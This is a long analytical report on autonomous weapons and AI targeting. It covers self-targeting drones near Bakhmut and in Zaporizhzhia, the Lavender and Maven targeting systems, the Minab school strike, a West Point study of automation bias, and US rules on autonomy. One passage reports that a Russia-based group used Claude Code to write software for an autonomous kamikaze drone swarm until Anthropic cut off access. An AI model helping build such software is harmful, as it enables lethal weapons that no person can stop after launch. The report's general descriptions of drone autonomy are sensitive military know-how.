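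When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, a human can't stay in the loop, but the drone doesn't have to attack. Somebody has to decide beforehand what it will do if the link fails. It could turn back, crash in an empty field, or carry on towards an object the pilot has already marked. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which a jammer cannot affect. The fibre lets the pilot keep the video feed until the end of the flight, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. An army that lets drones select their own targets has therefore chosen this over several alternatives, each with drawbacks.

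The published accounts of the two attacks described below do not mention a jammer breaking the radio link in flight. The Ukrainian drones cut their own link on arrival, and the Russian drones had no antenna. Their makers may have expected jamming. But defenders also often find drones by detecting their radio signals, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has a reason to leave out the link even where nobody is jamming.

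Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gives a different reason for sending machines into combat. He said it saves Ukrainian soldiers' lives, in an interview reported in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. That is a good reason to replace infantry with drones, but a piloted drone already keeps its pilot some distance from the fighting.

The number of drones is a fairly weak reason to remove the pilot. NV cites a Pentagon official's estimate that Ukraine will produce 6 to 7 million small FPV drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. That is roughly 17,000 a day. If each pilot could fly ten a day, Ukraine would need 1,700 trained pilots working each day, which is a lot but feasible for a large army. A shortage of pilots would be a much stronger reason if commanders wanted to launch thousands of drones in the same hour.

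### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test that had taken place about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian Embassy press event in London. According to his account, as summarised in SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they switched to a "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them.

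Nobody could watch what the drones did, because they sent back no video and had no other connection to the people who had launched them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones flew over the area later, and from their pictures the Ukrainians concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

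The claim that these drones killed people depends on pictures from a later flight and on Kokhanovskyy's word. Pictures of bodies can show that people died, but not necessarily what killed them. The two armies were fighting hard over Chasiv Yar, and a shell or a piloted drone could have hit the same soldiers first. Even if the quadcopters did kill them, the pictures would not show whether the soldiers had been armed, already wounded or surrendering.

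The count also doesn't show what happened to most of the drones. If each drone struck one target, hitting two soldiers and a truck would have taken only three of the ten. The other seven may have hit the same truck, crashed, failed to explode or struck something that the later flight did not find.

Later accounts sound more certain than this evidence justifies. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the maker "confirmed" the deaths and puts the number at two, while *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts it at two or more. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

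Kokhanovskyy, the chief of Aero Center, has some reason to exaggerate. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, so a story in which autonomous drones work is good advertising. But Ukraine's present rules would forbid the attack he describes, and a Ukrainian arms maker gains little by embarrassing the government. The test probably took place roughly as described, but its results are much less certain.

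Once the drones had cut the link, nobody could stop an attack or notice if a drone malfunctioned or drifted out of its area. The people who launched them had chosen an area where they presumably expected to find only enemy troops, but they could not account for a soldier who surrendered after the launch. The attack left no independent record of what the drones attacked. A commander could still be held responsible for ordering the launch, but it is hard to establish what that responsibility covers.

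A defender of the test could reasonably compare it with artillery. A gunner who fires at a map square 10 kilometres away cannot see the target or recall the shell, and may kill someone who is trying to surrender. A drone that attacks only soldiers and vehicles might do less damage to whatever else is in the square. The comparison is fair when the area is small, the flight is short and the civilians have left. It becomes less convincing the longer the drones search, because a shell lands within a minute or two of the order, roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a searching drone goes wherever its software finds a match.

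One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test had shown that armies fight better with humans in the loop. That is possible, but Ukraine's rules could also explain why the company did not try again. People outside the project can't tell, because nobody has published how many of the ten drones worked.

This may not have been the first attack of its kind. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government had used drones in 2020 against retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and described it as able to attack without a data link to its operator. But the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that one had selected its own target during the retreat. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button.

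### Ukraine's rule and its tests in Crimea

Ukraine officially maintains that it fields no weapon that can select and attack targets without a human. Published descriptions of the underlying rule differ slightly. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Read literally, this would also ban lock-on, which Ukrainian units have used for years. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, which fits better with what the army does. Officials at the London press event said the government was already discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rule.

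The difference matters in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems there that select their own targets, Meduza reports. A ban that protects only people would allow such a test against an unoccupied radar. It is less clear whether it would allow one against a fuel lorry, since software that recognises lorries may not be able to tell whether there is a driver in the cab.

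Nobody has reported any deaths from the Crimean tests, but this is only weak evidence that there were none. Russia controls the ground, and if the drones send back no video, as at Bakhmut, the Ukrainians may not know what they hit. Fedorov, the former minister, expects these systems to spread and autonomous drones to end up fighting each other. He described weapons that attack independently as the next stage of military development. Drones fighting each other would raise far fewer objections than a drone hunting soldiers, for the same reasons that Phalanx is relatively uncontroversial.

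### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people the drone killed: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

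The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that looks like a large model aeroplane and is produced in great numbers by Russia. It was flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed it to fly to that petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks would select the exact point of attack. By this account, people chose the place and the category of target, and the software was to choose which tank to hit.

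Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the July attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russia began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May. Ukraine had also found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before the attack.

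The New York Times relied on what Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic teams had learned from the wreckage. Officials also showed its reporters two Russian drones that had crashed without exploding, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each one. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed from the photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. The company said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track what resellers do. The claims about the software come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia but was also the only side able to examine the drones.

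The findings support different parts of the conclusion:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch | Whether it selected a target or flew to a fixed point |
| A Jetson Orin computer | The drone had enough computing power to recognise objects | Whether the computer only handled navigation |
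| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing them with the ground below | How it picked what to hit |
| Code listing types of object | Its makers meant it to select targets such as propane tanks | Whether it had selected one before it hit the wall |

The missing antenna is good evidence that the human was out of the loop. It does not by itself show that the machine chose its target, because a cruise missile also flies to a fixed point without a pilot. Bondar told The New York Times that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. They are weaker evidence about any particular attack because, as Nvidia pointed out, the modules have many uses. Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile. The claim that the machine was to choose the final target depends mainly on the code.

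It matters which drone the code came from, and the accounts differ. Ukrainian officials cited by Meduza say the readable computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators read modules both from the attack and from intact test drones. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, mentions only drones that had not exploded. Meduza also notes that The New York Times did not show the remains of the fatal drone.

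If the code came only from other drones, investigators inferred how the fatal drone worked from its similarity to the others. That inference would still be reasonable, because the drones were the same type, had no antennas and struck the same city.

Even if all the findings are correct, Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because the drone hit a building on the way, not because its software mistook them for a propane tank. This was a navigation failure, which better target-recognition software would not have prevented. A pilot with a live picture might have steered round the building or turned away on seeing people below, but might also have attacked anyway. United Nations investigators found that Russian drone pilots in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see clearly through the drones' cameras.

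Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is accurate, but it understates what the operators decided. They picked a petrol station in an inhabited city and sent explosives to burn its fuel. The fire could have killed people even if the drone had worked perfectly. Calling the deaths the work of an autonomous machine risks drawing attention away from that decision, which people made before the launch and with time to think.

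As at Bakhmut, nobody could abort the attack or notice the malfunction, which a pilot would have noticed at once. Any judgement about who might be near the petrol station was made before take-off. Someone in the Russian forces chose the station and could in principle answer for that choice, but the published findings do not identify that person.

### What survives when nobody was watching

A piloted FPV drone sends video until impact, and the pilot's equipment can record it. The attacker owns the recording and may hide it or publish only the successes, but an inquiry could demand it or a soldier could leak it. If the drone has no video link, any record is on board, where the explosion would probably destroy it.

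Small Wars Journal expects this to make alleged violations of the laws of war harder to verify and easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers it impossible to verify what drones on jammed missions saw or attacked, even after the strike. That seems too strong, because investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a great deal from the drones' computers. But they were lucky that some of the drones came down unexploded in a city Ukraine controls, and that the Russians had not encrypted the computers. The Russians could easily encrypt them in the next version, and they have good reason to, because an unencrypted computer also helps Ukraine learn how to defeat the drone.

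The kind of data investigators found also affected what they could learn. Terrain images and code that Russian technicians loaded before take-off are evidence of the plan, but only pictures the drone took in flight could show what was in front of its camera when the software picked a target. Meduza describes images that someone had loaded into the module, while Tu.no describes images and mapping that the drone made on the way. If Tu.no is right, the investigators may have had something close to a record of the flight.

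Near Bakhmut, by contrast, the people who launched the drones could describe the plan but did not know what had happened, and the remains of the drones lay among Russian positions. The public learned of the test two years later because one participant talked about it. A count of autonomous attacks would miss those in which the drones exploded as intended and the people who launched them kept quiet, so the true number may well be higher than the few known cases.

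An army could keep a better record. A second drone could follow at a distance and film. The later flight at Bakhmut was a crude version of this. Alternatively, each drone could store its pictures and send them in a burst before impact, if there was a break in the jamming. These measures would add cost and weight, a transmission might give the drone away, and the pictures could be used as evidence against the army.

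### Help with the software

In 2025 the main obstacle to such drones seemed to be developing them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that AI could remove the need for a link with the operator, but that the work is slow and expensive, requiring new algorithms, a lot of computing power and long testing. The computers found in Zaporizhzhia suggest that the hardware on each drone is no longer a serious expense. The software may also be getting easier to develop.

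In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers operations it had disrupted in the previous months. In one, a group in Russia used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of FPV drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The developers called the project "DronDoc". The software was supposed to coordinate the drones, recognise targets and decide to attack without an operator, according to *Anthropic заблокувала російський проєкт автономних дронів-камікадзе з ШІ* (Алексєєв, 2026).

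The developers were freelancers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and theirs was one of six weapons cases in Anthropic's report. Three of the others were in China, one was in Yemen and one was also part of Russia's weapons work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. Anthropic explains in a related post that improving any step between finding a target and attacking it has typically required experienced analysts or highly trained engineers. If freelancers can now do some of that work with a commercial tool, more groups will be able to try to build a self-targeting drone.

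Anthropic's finding is evidence of an attempt but does not show that the swarm ever flew. Working code also does not guarantee a working weapon. In the Yemeni case, the group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Cutting off the developers' access does not undo the work they had already finished, because Claude Code had been saving its output directly into their project's files.

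This case left a kind of record that neither attack did. Anthropic could examine what the developers had asked for while they were still building the software, before anyone had launched a drone. It could do so only because they were using a model on its servers. Developers who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers leave no such record with the company that made it.

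## Targeting software with a human who approves: Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to propose targets, with a person officially approving each strike. This keeps a human in the loop, unlike the drones near Bakhmut, which attacked without anyone's approval. But software can propose targets much faster than people can check them, so the person may do little more than agree.

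The main reason for using such software is the number of targets. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The quotation comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Israeli and Palestinian journalists.

### From sensor data to a list of targets

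Armed forces call these programs *decision-support systems*. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. They take in satellite and drone images, radar tracks, intercepted calls and social media posts. Vision models detect vehicles, buildings and changes in the terrain, while language models search text for people, places and plans. The software then combines the results into one picture and ranks the possible actions. A person can accept or reject each proposal, but starts from information that the software has already filtered.

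The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that planners click, drag and drop to prepare a strike. Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions required. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

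Approval comes fairly late in the process. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that American targeting doctrine has six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing the available weapons, the commander's decision, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In the second phase, staff are supposed to verify that a target is lawful and that the information about it is current. The commander relies on their work when deciding in the fourth. Military lawyers also review the targets, but a lawyer reading an out-of-date file has no way to tell that it is.

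### Lavender

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 described a program called Lavender to +972 Magazine. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it looked for the same features in everyone else. The Unit 8200 commander's book gives examples of such features for a similar machine, including changing phone or address often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

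Somebody still had to choose the score above which a person became a target. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90% were right. The officers said the army then let them adopt the list without examining the evidence for each name. One, who claimed to have had "zero added value as a human", described spending 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man, because the armed groups included no women.

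Such a check would catch few mistakes. The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. If a militant gave his phone to his wife, the officer might hear a woman's voice and stop the strike, but would approve it if the phone had gone to the militant's brother.

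An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake. The true figure could be higher, because lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. Not everyone on the list was bombed, so this figure is not a death toll. But the army often attacked these targets at home at night, and two officers said it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

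The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this account. They told The Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Their directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

Some of the army's account is compatible with what the officers said, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war, when they may not have followed those rules. The two accounts do conflict over whether software was used to predict who was a militant. On this point, +972 Magazine has footage of a 2023 lecture that supports the officers' account. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described ranking people by their similarity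 to known militants, but also insisted that people take the final decisions.

The 20-second figure is harder to establish. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. But Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

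A longer review would have been possible, but it would have taken much more staff time. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer review in 37 days. One officer said that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The shortage of time was therefore partly the result of decisions about how many people to target and how many analysts to assign.

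Another officer defended the software as calmer than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable worry about human reviewers. But after the same attack, people in the same army also chose the threshold and how many civilians it was acceptable to kill, and the software did not make those decisions calmer.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

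The average time available for each target depends on how many people are reviewing:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

| Reviewers on duty at any time | First day (1,000 targets) | Average over 38 days (342 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

Nobody has published the real number of reviewers. Ten on duty at a time would match a 20-person cell, like the army corps's, working in two shifts. The 14-minute estimate also assumes that one person reviews each target, that reviewers do nothing else, and that they do all the work on the day of the strike. If two people had to review each target, each would have half as long. But planners had chosen many of the targets long before, and Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before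 an attack, so the true figure could be much higher than 14 minutes.

A reviewer with fourteen minutes can compare an old satellite photograph of a building with a new one if both are in the file, but probably cannot investigate what the building is used for.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That objective doesn't account for the people near a target or whether hitting it helps win the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

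### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Fragments and video suggested that the missiles were American Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible.

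The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security says it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. It had its own fence, three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. It also had a website or other online presence for years.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school in Iran. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with target information, still listed the building as part of the base, and that Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that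 the military's systems did not share information.

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases flagged the intelligence on some Iranian targets as severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. If so, people overrode the software when they should have heeded its warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it is specific, and the Pentagon could easily disprove it by publishing the records.

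The evidence that AI caused the strike is weaker. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered the intelligence and reviewed the images, and say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. An automated comparison of satellite photographs, or an internet search, might have revealed the school. Just Security suggests, however, that Maven could have made a ten-year-old mistake look like new analysis if it imported the old label without checking it. O'Connor says press reports citing American officials also mention over-reliance on AI.

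Maven reportedly included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The New York Times (2026) says Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school as a target.

*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier that does not know how the military used its model is relying on the military's procedures when it says that a human decides.

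Speed may still have contributed. A headquarters that can process 1,000 targets in a day has less reason to leave out those it has not rechecked. But the same mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

The decision about this building, which had been a school for about ten years, was also not urgent. An attacker has good reason to hit missile launchers and ships on the first day, before they can move, but a strike on a building can wait until somebody has looked at a recent photograph. Three missiles struck the compound, and the second reportedly hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the children after the first. It is unclear whether anyone had a chance to reconsider between the strikes.

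The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026. An outside general gave Central Command a report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Cohen. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One American official said the general's inquiry replaced that review, and that the delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the November elections, which have now passed (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

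Unlike the drones at Bakhmut, this attack left many records, including the target file, the warnings and interviews with the people involved. The Pentagon controls all of them, so the public cannot yet learn from them who approved the target or what that person saw.

### Testing automation bias at West Point

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine (an *error of commission*) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an *error of omission*). In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for errors of commission. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

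Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants received no advice in some rounds.

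To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at how participants responded to AI advice in the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was correct. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

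The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. Some may have distrusted the AI, while others may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when told the source was well tested, which suggests they paid attention to evidence of reliability.

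The experiment suggests that training may help, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The experiment also provides little evidence about combat. The cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey for a little course credit, with nobody's life at stake and no commander demanding more targets. They always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list starts with the machine's answer. The test also did not cover errors of omission, such as failing to ask about a school that no system has flagged.

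Reliable software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Similarly, one of the Lavender officers said that staff checked more carefully at first, then stopped because the system was usually right.

Rubber-stamping can also come from command pressure rather than automation bias. The officers who used Lavender said their superiors expected them to treat its output almost as an order. Teaching them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless the army also let them act on their doubts.

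### When approval is real oversight

An approval adds protection only if the reviewer has time to check, information that did not come from the system, authority to refuse, and no reason to fear refusing. These conditions depend on one another. In the Minab case, an extra hour would not have helped a reviewer who had only the old database. Another look at the same display would have done little to help the Patriot crews of 2003.

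Independent information is probably the hardest to provide, since software like Maven is useful because it puts everything in one place. One remedy is to make somebody outside the targeting staff responsible for looking for civilians. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled it back before the war, according to Michigan Public (2026). A cheaper remedy is for the software to block a fixed target from being forwarded until someone has attached a recent photograph. Commanders could still override the block, but they would have to sign the override.

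Formal authority is also not enough if people expect to suffer for using it. The officers who used Lavender described superiors shouting for more targets. The president said American strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the Defense Intelligence Agency angered the White House by finding that they had not. The agency's director later lost his job, Cohen reports. That assessment came after an attack, but an analyst with doubts about a target could conclude that voicing them would put their own job at risk.

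An army can test whether its reviewers are doing anything by counting how many targets they refuse. If a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 errors and the reviewers refuse only 10 targets, at least 90 errors get through. A low refusal rate could also mean that the list has few errors, so the army would need to check a random sample independently, or add known errors during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such figures for the systems used in Gaza and Iran.

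## The United States military's rules, purchases and suppliers

The American strikes on Iran needed no special review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, because a person officially selected each target. The directive reserves its strictest checks for weapons that select targets by themselves. It does not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often think it does.

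### What Directive 3000.09 says

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can switch it off. Phalanx in automatic mode therefore qualifies. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. By this test, a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, while the ten quadcopters sent to search an area near Bakhmut were autonomous.

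The directive requires that commanders and operators of either kind of weapon be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say what level is appropriate. In 2016, American diplomats said this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). The judgment can come well before the attack. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that the civilians have left, and release a weapon that will hunt for tanks there for twenty minutes. That may satisfy the directive even if nobody can stop the weapon after launch.

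O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the directive requires human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons. This is right if oversight includes deciding when and where to use the weapon, but the requirement does not mean that a person watches each attack.

The directive sets stricter requirements for the weapon itself, which must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. A drone without an antenna could not ask, so it would have to break off. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to fool it.

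Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the head of research joining the first and the head of purchasing joining the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the software or the list of targets requires a new review, so a contractor could not lawfully turn a lock-on drone into a self-targeting one with an unreviewed update.

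Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base by attacking objects, when an attack comes too fast or in too great numbers;
- supervised weapons that attack objects to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers.

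The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A law for the 2026 fiscal year, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers.

The boundary between the two categories is less clear in practice than on paper. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter during the twenty minutes before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. The directive does not resolve this question, even though whether the swarm needed a senior review depends on it.

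The directive covers weapons, and targeting software such as Maven, which suggests targets to a person, is not obviously a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That could bring programs like Maven under the directive.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. A spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Tan knows of no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one. Projects under development, including an armed autonomous jet ski called Whiplash, could eventually become such weapons.

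### An overdue revision and an unfinished law

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could lead to either looser or tighter rules. It states that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI, but it also requires systems that people can monitor and correct. Michael Horowitz, a former official who helped write the previous policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change, and that a rule about fast-moving technology needs updating. Another former official, Shanahan, thought the deadline was tight.

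Congress has been working on rules that a defense secretary could not rewrite alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense policy bill by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the existing review into law and require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

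The Senate text is much stricter than the directive in some respects. It would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets. A machine like the Bakhmut quadcopters, with no connection to anyone after arrival, would seem to fail the supervision requirement. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. Such a record might have exposed Patriot's problems before 2003.

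The same committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to carry out the testing rules.

The House committee's June version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December (Smith 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The Senate committee's provisions will become law only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

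### Measuring the cost of delay

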